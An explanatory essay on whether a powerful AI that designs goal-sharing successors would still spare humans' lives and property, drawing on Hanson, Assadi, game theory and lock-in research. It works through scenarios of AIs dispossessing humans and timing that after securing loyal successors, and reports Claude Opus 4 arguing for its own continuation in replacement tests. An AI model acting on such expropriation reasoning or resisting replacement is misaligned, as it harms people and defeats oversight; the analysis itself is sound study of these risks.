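# Does an AI That Designs Its Own Successors Need a Norm Protecting Weaker Agents?

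## The precedent argument and the objection to it

The precedent argument is one of several proposed reasons why a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might let humans live and keep their property. It relies on the AI's self-interest and does not require the AI to be kind or anyone to have managed to give it human values. An AI that is strong today may be weak once better AIs exist, and how it treats the weak now may affect how those later AIs treat it. The economist Robin Hanson has put forward versions of the idea since 1994.

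Suppose that an AI runs most of the world's factories, laboratories and power stations. Humans still own land, houses and shares, but they do no work that the AI needs, and they could not stop it from taking everything they own. The AI also expects technical progress to soon produce AIs as far above it as it is above humans. If it takes the humans' property now, it helps to create a world in which stronger agents take from weaker ones, and it will later be one of the weaker ones. That seems to give it a reason to hold back. But suppose also that the AI will design those later AIs itself. It can try to build them so that they want what it wants, or so that they cannot break a promise to it. If it succeeds, it seems to have nothing left to fear from them, so its reason for sparing humans seems to disappear.

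A successor is a later, more capable AI that takes over an earlier AI's position. It may be built separately, or the earlier AI may become it by modifying itself. A lineage is a series of AIs in which each one built or designed the next. A dominant AI, which some writers call a "singleton", is an AI, or a group of AIs with one set of goals, that no other agent can successfully oppose. A protective norm is a shared expectation that stronger agents do not kill or dispossess weaker ones, even when they could gain by it.

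### Hanson's slippery slope

The moral half of the idea is older than Hanson's version. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" from I. J. Good, an early writer on machine intelligence: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge thought the rule wonderful, but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it because its game-theoretic payoff is so hard to spell out. Your superiors had no part in your dealings with your inferiors, and it is not obvious why they should care. Hanson added a mechanism that could supply the payoff.

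Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined that people learn to copy human brains into computers before they learn to program a human-level intelligence from scratch. The copies, or "uploads", can run faster than people and duplicate themselves cheaply, so they soon take over most kinds of work. In the favourable case, ordinary humans still grow rich, because they lent the uploads the money for their hardware and collect the repayments. Hanson used a comparison to explain why the uploads would go on paying. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, because they have tall friends and know that the blond people might be next, and after them anybody. A footnote extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

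The 1994 essay gives the precedent argument only a few lines. Hanson explained how it works in 2009, in the Overcoming Bias post *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Everyone outside some small group could always agree to rob or kill its members; people today could do it to retirees, the sick or the idle rich. Organising such an attack takes a lot of effort, so the first group of victims must be large enough to make it worthwhile. Having done it once, the attackers can do it again with less effort, and smaller groups become worth attacking. Each attacker also belongs to some smaller group and can see this coming, so fear of later attacks may be enough to prevent the first.

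An AI deciding whether to join an attack has to weigh its gain against the risk that its own choice adds. In an invented example, joining would add 5 percent to the AI's wealth and raise its chance of losing everything in a later round by 10 percentage points. Its expected loss is about twice its gain, so it does better to abstain even if it cares nothing for the victims. If the added risk is only one percentage point, it does better to join. If the others will attack regardless, an AI that abstains alone gives up its share of the spoils and is hardly any safer.

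Hanson added that attacks are riskier and more disruptive when the victims live mixed in with everyone else. Such victims hear of the plan early, suggest other targets and retaliate against whoever proposed it, and their removal disrupts the lives of many people who were never targets. Groups that live apart have less of this protection, and in his 1994 essay Hanson used this to explain why wars between neighbouring nations and slave revolts are more common than massacres of tall people. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among humans and to borrow and trade through the same institutions, and thought it might be especially unwise to treat them as property.

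In this form, the argument concerns contemporaries. Blond people are no stronger than short people, and no group in the story grows weaker relative to the others. The short people hold back because they cannot tell which group will be targeted next. But an AI looking ahead to its successors knows roughly who will be able to harm it and has some time to prepare.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson's other comparison comes closer to that case. In *Prefer Law to Values*, an Overcoming Bias post from the previous day, Hanson likened humans among far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees look for people they like, low prices and safety from robbery, and need not care much whether the locals want their skills. On this view, the robots' values matter little so long as the robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves. Even a small share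 of the wealth in so rich a world would support humans comfortably.

Retirees suit the argument better than tall people do, because workers expect to become retirees. Hanson (2012), in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, treated trouble between humans and superintelligent machines as an ordinary conflict between generations, in which the later generation tends to be more capable. Hanson favoured strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, because descendants would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling the contracts they relied on themselves.

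The comparison applies to AIs only if they too expect to retire in some sense. In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2026) pressed this point on Guive Assadi, whose *The case for AI property rights* applies similar reasoning to property law. Filan suggested that AIs that still do useful work could cut off everyone who does not, without fearing the same treatment. Assadi replied by considering three grades of AI, labelled A, B and C, of which A is the weakest. The A AIs are useful for now, but they will probably stop being useful one day while still holding the property they have saved, and they will then be in the same position the humans were in. Filan pointed out that this answer assumes that AI progress continues after humans have dropped out of the economy, and that every AI expects to be left behind by it. An AI becomes obsolete in this sense when later agents are so far ahead that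 it has nothing they need and no means of resisting them.

Assadi did not want to put much weight on the example of human retirees, since people have special norms about the old. Filan added that humans retire because they age, and it is not clear that software has to age. The retiree comparison shows that a society can protect people whose labour it no longer needs, but it is weaker evidence that agents without parents or old age would do the same.

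A small risk per generation can also add up quickly. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his later word for an upload) offers the hope that humans become "the retirees of this new world". The economist Bryan Caplan responded to that passage in an exchange on Econlib (2016). Ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent, which implies about a hundred generations. Hanson replied that a reasonable hope is quite different from a guarantee.

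Caplan's calculation assigns every generation the same risk. That is open to doubt, since a norm that has lasted fifty generations is probably harder to break than a new one. But if the rate is roughly right, an em that plans to live on its savings for a human year faces odds similar to those humans face. Because the norm may well collapse during its retirement, the em has less reason to make sacrifices now.

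### Four conditions

Hanson nowhere lists the premises, but they are not hard to extract. An AI with no other motive for restraint has a reason of this kind to spare humans only if all of the following hold:

Condition 1: The AI expects to be weaker than some later agent.

Condition 2: That later agent does not share the AI's goals, and no commitment compels it to spare the AI.

Condition 3: That later agent's conduct towards the AI depends on how the AI treated those weaker than itself.

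Condition 4: The later agent counts humans among the "weaker agents" whose treatment sets the precedent.

An AI that expects always to be the strongest agent fails the test. The requirement that the later agent's conduct depend on the AI's own record is harder to judge, and it raises Vinge's puzzle again. In Hanson's mechanism, an attack today makes it easier to organise a coalition for an attack tomorrow. A single dominant successor has no coalition to organise, so a precedent cannot make an attack easier for it in that way. It would need some other reason to care what its predecessor did.

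The inclusion of humans is also open to dispute. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours, just as people respect one another's property but don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2010, Hanson advised humans to make the line between "them" and "us" less conspicuous than other lines, and to make sure that robots keep the peace among themselves through the institutions they share with humans. He added that this did not mean there was nothing to fear from robots.

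### The objection

The most important objection for an AI with successors is to Condition 2. Under this objection, later AIs will be stronger but need not be hostile or free to do as they like. In one version, the AI shapes its successors' values so that they pursue its goals and have no motive to act against it. In the other, the AI secures commitments that it can verify in advance will be kept, so that even a successor with different goals will spare it.

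Yudkowsky and Soares write that one AI might outrun its competitors and control the world, or several AIs might build a single successor to represent their combined goals. If distinct AIs remain, they may be able to inspect each other's minds to verify that a partner is honest, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that all of them trust. In each case the AIs would be secure without any norm that covers humans. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it hard to predict whether one AI will dominate. They also count copies as a single AI if all of them work towards the same end, so a world with many machines could still have one dominant AI.

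This objection does not apply to the 1994 scenario, because no upload there can design a successor's mind to order. People make uploads by copying brains that they do not understand, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. The uploads' values still change, because lenders favour the candidates most likely to repay, and those willing to work for the lowest wages multiply. Hanson wrote that once people can build human-level AI cheaply, or modify minds substantially, the upload era is over and prediction becomes particularly hard. The objection applies to that later period. By 2012 Hanson had named two features of it that favour the objectors. Direct copying might keep the values of new generations closer to those of the old, and explicit encoding of values might make indoctrination more reliable.

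### What the AI wants to protect

Whether a like-minded successor removes an AI's fear depends on what the AI was afraid of losing. It may want its own program to keep running, some capable agent to go on pursuing its goals, or to keep its property, such as factories, money and computers. In human life these three concerns are closely tied together, and people arguing about AI survival can easily shift from one to another without noticing.

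*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the example of an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips to show how alien the goals of a very intelligent machine could be. Such an AI might own a thousand factories and build a successor with the same goal and twice the skill. Suppose the successor then switches the old AI off, melts it down for wire and takes over the factories. By the old AI's own standard, nothing has gone wrong, because there will be more paperclips, and it would have approved the plan beforehand. It did not need a norm against killing and dispossessing the weak. Honouring such a norm towards humans would only have prevented it from making paperclips from their property.

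If the AI's goal is instead to keep itself running, the same successor threatens its survival. Copying the goal word for word does not help, because the successor's goal would then be to keep itself running, not the older machine. The AI would have to build a successor whose goal is to keep the older machine running, and until it is sure it has done so, a norm protecting weaker agents has some value to it.

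Property can matter even to the paperclip maximiser. The old AI loses nothing by handing over its factories if its successor also wants paperclips. But if the successor turns out to want staples, the old AI's savings are its last means of getting any paperclips made, so it has a strong interest in a rule that lets obsolete agents keep what they own.

Bostrom argued that AIs will often put preserving their goals ahead of preserving any running copy. Software can move between machines and copy itself exactly, so such an agent need not attach much importance to any one copy, and the continuity of its goals may be a large part of what survival means for it. Evidence from actual models is more mixed. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic described fictional test scenarios in which its model Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. The model argued for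 its own continued existence even when the replacement shared its values, and especially when it did not, so neither concern for its goals nor concern for the running system is enough to explain its behavior. Fictional scenarios are weak evidence about what a far more capable AI would want, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, was broadly neutral about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, the numbers that make up a trained system, for at least as long as the company exists, but a model in storage cannot act on its goals.

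## The case that a powerful AI still needs a protective norm

An obsolete AI whose successor has different goals has little to rely on except its savings. The fullest recent version of the precedent argument, Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, is about savings and proposes that AIs earn wages and own property under the same law as humans. Assadi expects such AIs to leave human property alone even when nobody needs human labour any more and people live entirely off what they own.

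### Property as a focal point

Assadi compares humans in that world to Alaskans. Alaska has roughly a trillion dollars of wealth, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states have enough votes to amend the constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war over it. If they divided the seized wealth equally, each of the other Americans would get about 3,000 dollars. Their concern for Alaskans helps to restrain them, but Assadi thinks two consequences deter them more. Every other owner would fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they build would stop building, so there would be less to buy.

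Assadi illustrates the second cost with War Communism, the policy of 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said the policy cut industrial output by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures probably overstate the effect of expropriation alone.

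Taking property from humans who have stopped working might not do similar damage. Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that secure property is useful largely because it gives productive agents a reason to produce, and these humans produce nothing. If AIs confiscated human property but let every working AI keep its own, output might not fall. The remaining deterrent is an AI's fear that its own property would be taken next, so Assadi has to explain why an AI would think it could end up in the humans' position.

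This is partly because secure property is a focal point, a solution that parties settle on because each expects the others to find it obvious. AIs with different goals could argue endlessly about whose holdings deserve protection, but they avoid the argument if everyone keeps what they already legally own. Once some of them have made an exception by no longer protecting humans' property, an AI can no longer be sure which exception the rest will find obvious next. Assadi stresses that none of this requires the AIs to like humans, share their values or trade with them.

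It also doesn't require a human instinct for property, and Assadi doubts that one exists. In many hunter-gatherer bands, a skilled hunter who kept the meat would face ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. Assadi argues that large societies arrived at modern property because it solved a coordination problem, and that AIs with the same problem could keep it for the same reason. But the hunter-gatherer bands also show that a group can settle on a very different rule and enforce it just as firmly. A focal point is stable as long as everyone expects it to last, and those expectations can change.

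The rest of the explanation is that AIs become obsolete, as Assadi's example of the A, B and C AIs illustrates. Under a rule that took property from owners who do no useful work, the A AIs, the weakest of the three, would lose nothing today and would gain a share of human property. But the rule would apply to their own savings once better AIs had taken over their jobs. The same reasoning applies to the B AIs at a later date, and to the C AIs if something better than a C is coming.

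Assadi also suggested a version that does not depend on further progress, in which AIs may want to retire. An AI might work for some years and then stop to enjoy its wealth, and it would then want a rule that protects idle owners even if no better AI had come along. Filan replied that anyone building an AI for work would prefer it not to want this. Assadi answered that the prospect of retirement might make it work harder, as it does for startup founders who plan to work hard for ten years and then sail round the world. Assadi called the idea speculative and did not want to rely on it. An AI could also want such a rule for a plainer reason. A paperclip maximiser might invest its wages for decades before buying any paperclips, and until then it would depend on others to respect its ownership of the money.

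Assadi concedes that none of this restrains a single AI that can defeat everyone alone and doesn't need anyone else's work, because no other agent is left to learn from its actions. But such an AI may later meet a stronger agent, and a simple game shows how a protective norm could restrain even the strongest existing agent.

### A chain of ever stronger agents

Imagine a long series of agents, each a civilisation stronger than the last. Agent 2 discovers agent 1 and can either spare it or exploit it. Agent 3 later discovers agent 2 and faces the same choice, and so on. The weaker agent can never retaliate. The stronger agent gets 3 points if it exploits the weaker one and 2 if it spares it. The weaker agent gets 2 points if it is spared and 0 if it is exploited. Every agent in the middle of the series meets one weaker agent and one stronger agent, and its total depends on both encounters.

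| What the agent does to the one below | Total if the next agent spares it | Total if the next agent exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Spares it | 4 | 2 |
| Exploits it | 5 | 3 |

Exploiting earns an agent one more than sparing, whatever the next agent does. But each agent ends up with 3 if they all exploit and 4 if they all spare. A two-player game with this pattern is called a prisoner's dilemma. In the chain, however, the agent who suffers from a bad choice is never the one who could punish it.

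A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if this remains true after every possible history, including histories that would never arise if everyone followed the strategies. This stricter test rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out.

In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, every agent always exploits. If agent 6 will exploit agent 5 no matter what agent 5 does, agent 5 gains nothing by sparing agent 4.

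The other relies on a conditional rule: treat an agent as it treated the agent below it. Agent 1 has no record, so agent 2 simply spares it. If agent 5 exploited agent 4, which has behaved well, it would gain 1 now and lose 2 when agent 6 applied the rule to it. So agent 5 spares agent 4. Agent 6 spares agent 5 for the same reason, because agent 7 would otherwise exploit agent 6. The rule doesn't require agents to care about each other or an authority to enforce it.

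In this simple form, however, the rule fails the stricter test. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, point out the flaw in a game with the same structure. Suppose agent 4 has exploited agent 3. Under the rule, agent 5 should punish agent 4 by exploiting it. But agent 6 looks only at what agent 5 did, so it would exploit agent 5 in turn. Agent 5 gets 3 if it punishes and 4 if it forgives, so it forgives. Agent 4 can foresee this, so the threat of punishment doesn't stop it from exploiting agent 3.

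Two other rules avoid the flaw. Under a "grim trigger", each agent spares the one below it only if every earlier agent has done the same. After a single act of exploitation, every later agent exploits, so agent 5 has no reason to spare agent 4 because it expects to be exploited whatever it does. Under a "defector-detector" rule, agents distinguish exploitation from punishment. If agent 4 exploits agent 3, agent 5 exploits agent 4 in return, and agent 6 spares agent 5 because it was punishing agent 4. Punishing then gives agent 5 a total payoff of 5, so the threat is credible and the norm survives agent 4's violation.

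### When sparing pays

Real agents would be less sure of all this than the agents in the game. Let g be what an AI gains by exploiting a weaker agent now, and L what it would lose if a stronger agent exploited it later. Let d be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the AI gives today to a later loss. Its exposure, p, is the probability that it will face a stronger agent that doesn't share its goals and isn't bound to spare it. The precedent effect, q, is how much sparing weaker agents now raises the chance that the stronger agent will spare it. If that chance is 80 percent when the AI has spared weaker agents and 30 percent when it hasn't, q is 0.5.

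Exploiting brings in g at once. It also raises the probability of losing L later by p × q, and the AI discounts that loss by d. So the AI does better to spare the weaker agent when

d × p × q × L > g.

In the chain game, g is 1 and L is 2, so d × p × q has to exceed 0.5 for the AI to spare the weaker agent. With a discount factor (d) of 0.95, an exposure (p) of 0.9 and a precedent effect (q) of 0.7, the product is 0.60 and the AI spares it. If the precedent effect drops to 0.5, the product is 0.43 and the AI exploits the weaker agent.

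Suppose an American who owns 300,000 dollars could gain 3,000 by helping to plunder Alaska. She should leave Alaska alone if the product of her exposure, the precedent effect and the discount factor exceeds 0.01, which is the gain divided by her wealth. Even with values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.018, so she should leave Alaska alone. An AI that was already a hundred times as rich as all humans together would be in a similar position.

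The condition is harder to meet for a young AI that owns little. If it has 10 to lose and could take 8 from humans, the product has to exceed 0.8, but even three factors of 0.9 give only 0.73. If g is as large as L, the condition can't be met, because none of the factors can be greater than 1. An AI that isn't allowed to own anything is an extreme case of this, and Assadi's proposal to let AIs accumulate property can be understood as a way of raising L. The inequality slightly understates the strength of the argument, because it assumes that the AI gets to enjoy what it takes. If the AI has to store its loot, a later agent can take that as well.

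Most of the disagreement about AI successors concerns p and q. Conditions 1 and 2 of the precedent argument determine p. Conditions 3 and 4, which concern the AI's record and the place of humans in it, determine q. Because p and q are multiplied, the argument fails if either is near zero, unless the gain from exploiting is also tiny.

### If everyone knows which generation is last

Suppose everyone knows that agent 10 will be the last. Agent 10 has no one above it, so its exposure is zero and it exploits agent 9 whatever agent 9 has done. Agent 9 is certain to meet a stronger agent, but its own conduct won't change how that agent treats it. Its precedent effect is therefore zero, and it exploits agent 8. Agent 8 can work this out and exploits agent 7, and so on down to agent 2. The same backward induction applies to a chain of ten thousand agents, even though all but the last would be sure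 of meeting someone stronger.

The result closely resembles one in the theory of repeated games. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that if two players repeat the dilemma any finite number of times, they defect in every round of every equilibrium, although people who play such games often cooperate.

Uncertainty about the end can stop the unravelling. Suppose each agent has a fixed chance of being followed by a stronger one and must choose before learning whether it will be. Then no agent knows it is the last, and each has an exposure equal to that chance. If all of them follow the defector-detector rule and give later losses full weight, sparing the weaker agent is the better choice in the chain game whenever the chance is above one half, so even the agent that turns out to be last will have spared the one below it.

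In some games a far smaller doubt is enough. Backward induction requires more than each agent knowing which generation is last. Agent 2 must also know that agent 3 knows that agent 4 knows, and so on up the chain. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma an exponentially small departure from this kind of common knowledge already makes cooperation possible. But Neyman's players meet repeatedly, while an agent in the chain acts once and will refrain from exploiting only if its own exposure is high enough at that point. If it is 99 percent sure that nobody stronger will follow, its exposure is 0.01, and in the chain game it will exploit.

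An endless series of successors isn't enough either if everyone can see exposure declining. Technology may approach physical limits, making each new AI less likely than the last to meet a superior, until exposure falls below the level that sparing requires. If everyone can work out which agent will be first past that point, the chain unravels backward from that agent, as it does from a known last generation.

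Assadi and Filan discussed this possibility on AXRP. Filan could imagine a time when engineers had made every possible improvement to how each atom of matter is used. Assadi replied that economies also change for social reasons, such as new ways of running large companies, and that even fashion could make an AI obsolete. The AIs best at making one kind of novelty bracelet may not be the best at making the next. This is a reasonable account of how an AI could lose its job, but it does less to show that the AI would be exposed, since an AI put out of work by a change of fashion may still be able to defend its property.

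### Overlapping generations

Economists have studied similar chains for decades. In an overlapping-generations model, each generation lives for a limited time and overlaps with the next, and the series never ends. Peter Hammond used such a model in *Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?*, a chapter in a volume edited by Phelps (1975). In his Pension Game, each player decides whether to support the previous player and then depends on the next one for support. Pensioners, much like an obsolete AI, have nothing to offer in return. Hammond found that selfish players can still sustain an efficient pension scheme if they use trigger strategies. He thought it reasonable to expect them to do so, since they would see that it was in their own interest. Offerman and colleagues note that the grim trigger, one such strategy, works here only if the series of players is infinite and each player knows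 what all the earlier ones chose.

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, applied the idea to organisations that outlive their members. A worker about to leave has no reason to make an effort, and the others do not expect it. Younger workers do make an effort, because if one of them shirked, the arrangement would break down before they reached their own easy years. Cremer concluded that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Messner and Polborn (2003), in *Cooperation in Stochastic OLG games*, summarise Cremer's result as almost complete cooperation, provided the institution lasts for ever. The members must also be able to tell when somebody has shirked too early.

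*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proves the most general result of this kind. If players live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can come close to sustaining any outcome that benefits all of them. Economists call such results folk theorems. This one assumes that players can observe past conduct perfectly. *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022) makes the same assumption, and its proof shows how to restrain players who are about to retire. For a time before the oldest player retires, the others give it the best payoff the game allows, and they withhold this bonus if it misbehaves near the end.

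Players in Cremer's and Kandori's games deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish one another directly. An obsolete AI can't punish its successor directly, so Hammond's game is the closer match. In it, only later players punish, and they have to know what happened before their time.

Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, showed that with even mild limits on what players know about the past, they can sustain transfers between generations only if they choose partly at random. These equilibria break down once each player's preferences vary slightly and unpredictably, and then nobody transfers anything. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, found that in certain classes of games cooperation fails if newcomers can see only recent history.

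The chain game helps explain why a short memory does so much damage. Suppose agent 6 can see that agent 5 exploited agent 4, but not what agent 4 had done. If agent 6 exploits agent 5 regardless, nobody will be willing to punish, which is the flaw in the simple copying rule. If it spares agent 5, exploiters can pass as punishers. A slightly longer memory only moves the problem back, because whether agent 4 deserved punishment depends on whether agent 3 did, and so on.

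A public verdict on each case would remove the need for a long memory. *Intergroup cooperation and reputation for honesty in an OLG framework* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a model along these lines, in which honest players cooperate with everyone except those who have betrayed a cooperating partner, and such betrayals are public. AIs could keep better records than human generations do, but a dominant AI would probably control those records and would have a motive to list its victims as exploiters.

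### The Pension Game in the laboratory

Even with perfect records, a folk theorem shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, and universal exploitation remains one too. Partly for this reason, the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* does not treat infinite repetition or a random end date as a satisfactory solution to the backward-induction problem.

Offerman and colleagues tested which equilibrium people would choose by having 77 participants at Tilburg University play Hammond's game for money. A player who supported the previous one earned 50 guilders if the next player did likewise and 15 if not. A player who refused earned 70 if the next player gave support and 30 if not. After each choice there was a 90 percent chance that another player would follow, which is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Only 5 of 31 choices were cooperative. The experimenters gave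 a second group advice from an earlier participant, who recommended the grim trigger and explained why it was in everyone's interest. Cooperation rose to 11 of 30 choices, but 42 percent of this group still wrote down a strategy of always refusing support.

These results allow a rough estimate of q. In the second group, the next player cooperated after 60 percent of cooperative choices and after 29 percent of refusals, a precedent effect of about 0.31. With these payoffs, cooperating would have earned more than refusing only if the next player had cooperated after about 76 percent of cooperative choices. Players who cooperated earned 36 guilders on average, and players who refused earned 42.50.

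The grim trigger itself also reduced cooperation. When the researchers simulated long sequences from the strategies the second group had submitted, cooperation soon fell to 7 percent, because a single refusal made every grim player after it refuse too. With the defector-detector rule in place of the grim trigger, cooperation reached 23 percent.

The participants were people making a single decision after a few practice rounds, and AIs might be much better at seeing how their own conduct affects a long chain. But in this population, a better reasoner would have had no more reason to cooperate, because refusing was more profitable. Assadi's AIs would start with a working system of property law that they already used, which is firmer than a stranger's advice and might raise q considerably. The law would still have to raise q even though some of the AIs might exploit the weak whatever the others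 did.

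## The case that shaping successors' values makes the norm unnecessary

Property law might raise the precedent effect, q, but a selfish AI whose exposure, p, is zero has no reason to spare humans even under a perfect legal system. The first form of the objection is that an AI able to design its successors can bring p close to zero by building them to want what it wants.

### Judging a successor by present goals

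In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) predicted that almost every self-improving system will protect its utility function, the rule that scores each possible outcome by how much the system wants it. He explains why in the transcript of a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An AI that improves its own learning algorithm benefits for the rest of its existence, but if the same edit slightly changes its goals, the damage lasts just as long, and the AI measures that damage by its current goals. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The book-loving agent has every reason to prevent this change, even if the altered agent would be very efficient at burning books.

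The same test applies when an AI builds a separate machine. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips is choosing between two designs for a successor. One also wants paperclips and would make 200 tonnes a year. The other wants staples and would make 400 tonnes of staples a year and no paperclips. The AI scores both designs by how many paperclips they would make, so it builds the first. If it scored each design by that design's own goal, it would prefer the staple maker. It might score a successor that only wanted the sun to rise tomorrow even higher, because that goal is almost certain to be met. The argument for goal preservation therefore assumes that the AI scores every design by the AI's present goals, and that it foresees how a design with other goals would behave.

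Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity" and restricts it to final goals. A paperclip maximiser would still stop wanting steel if it learned that plastic was cheaper. Bostrom also says an agent might change even its final goals to become a more trustworthy partner, because other agents have preferences about what it wants, because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be, or because part of its goal takes too many resources to store. A dominant AI has no partners to reassure and can ignore other agents' preferences, so it has fewer reasons than most agents to let its final goals change.

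Humans are less careful to preserve their values. People decide to have children while expecting parenthood to change what they care about. Bostrom suggested that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are, and an AI could have the same difficulty. Omohundro expected an AI to work out its goals and state them explicitly before changing anything else, because its later versions will want to modify themselves too.

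Greater intelligence would not by itself make the successors kinder. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will correct whatever it currently regards as a flaw. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't regard that as a flaw. They add that an AI with a drive like human curiosity might, on reflection, replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of information. That example complicates goal preservation, because an AI with conflicting drives has to decide which ones its successors should inherit.

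### A stronger agent that is not a stranger

A successor with the same goals as the old AI is stronger but does not threaten those goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs will often decline to build better AIs for fear of losing control of them. He makes an exception in a footnote, where he says that if the new system were perfectly aligned with its creator's highest priorities, the creator "might accept replacement gladly". *Basic AI drives*, an article on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can take control.

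An AI that also wants to keep running, or to keep its factories, has to word its successor's goal more carefully. Salib imagines an AI that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it copies this goal into a successor, the successor gets credit only for its own paperclips, and the two compete. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be the default, because training usually has to reward a system for what that system does. The two AIs no longer compete if both get credit for every paperclip in the universe. An AI that values its own survival or property can instead write a successor's goal that refers to the original AI's particular machine and factories.

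Such an instruction protects the AI and, unlike the norm, doesn't require it to spare anybody else. In the chain game, an AI with an exposure of 0.9 and a precedent effect of 0.7 spared the weaker agent. If careful design lowers its exposure to 0.05, the product falls from 0.60 to 0.03 and the AI exploits the weaker agent.

A richer AI would need much more reliable successors before it stopped caring about precedent. With the same discount factor and precedent effect, an AI a hundred times as rich as all humans combined would keep sparing them until its exposure fell below about 1.5 percent.

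It may not even try to get that low. Suppose the paperclip AI finds a third design that would make 1,000 tonnes a year but has a 10 percent chance of wanting something else. The AI can expect 900 tonnes of paperclips a year from this design and only 200 from the loyal one, so it builds the riskier successor and accepts an exposure of 0.1. An agent that judges everything by its present goals will sacrifice some skill to get a loyal successor, but it will accept one that is less likely to be loyal if the gain in skill is large enough.

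### The last independent player

In the chain game, cooperation unravelled when everyone knew which generation would be last. Assadi answered that progress, or at least economic change, may never stop. But loyal successors can end the chain even if progress continues. Suppose agent 7 learns how to pass on its goals. Agents 8, 9 and 10 are each stronger than the one before, but they all pursue agent 7's goals, so they count as the same player in the game. Agent 7 will never meet a stronger agent with different goals, so it exploits agent 6 however well agent 6 has behaved. If agent 6 can foresee this, it gains nothing by sparing agent 5, and by backward induction the same is true of each agent down to agent 2. The precedent argument therefore depends on new independent agents continuing to appear, and these can stop appearing even while machines keep improving.

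The earlier agents can reason this way only if they know when agent 7 will arrive. Suppose instead that each new agent has a 10 percent chance of being able to control its successors, and nobody can tell in advance which agents will have that ability. If an agent without it spares the agent below, it gets 2 points now and has a 90 percent chance of getting 2 more from a successor that follows the defector-detector rule. Its expected total is 3.8, compared with 3 if it exploits the agent below.

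This uncertainty doesn't restrain the last player, because an AI that has built loyal successors knows it will never meet a stronger stranger. Suppose each generation has a 10 percent chance of producing such an AI, and every other agent spares humans. It would then take ten generations on average for one to arrive, and humans would have about a 35 percent chance of getting through the first ten unharmed.

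An AI that is unsure whether its successor will be loyal has a temporary reason to hold back. It can leave humans alone while it builds and tests the successor, then take their property once it is satisfied with the results. If humans couldn't resist at the start, they are unlikely to be able to resist later, so the AI loses little by waiting. How long humans keep their property then depends on how hard it is for the AI to become sure of its successor.

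### Keeping control over many generations

A dominant AI would need a long series of loyal successors, and small errors could accumulate. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), examines whether anyone could keep a set of values in force for so long. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The paper defines global value lock-in as a situation where the range of values that powerful actors might hold shrinks sharply, and any powerful actor becomes very unlikely to later adopt values outside that range.

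The philosopher William MacAskill summarised their proposed mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a world power that wants to enforce a constitution indefinitely. The power first builds an AGI with that goal. It then either gives the AGI control of the army and police, or makes sure that all military and police robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. The power stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Because the working AGIs will learn and change, the power periodically reloads the original to check that they have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

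Digital copies also allow error correction. Suppose there are five copies, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of damage at a given place between inspections. If the inspectors restore whatever most copies agree on, they restore the wrong content only when at least three copies are damaged at the same place, which happens about once in 100,000 inspections. More copies or more frequent inspections reduce the risk further.

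MacAskill argues that values have changed so much partly because rulers die and cannot precisely determine the values of the generation that replaces them. New technology could remove both limits. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill also expects fewer upheavals from new inventions once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can.

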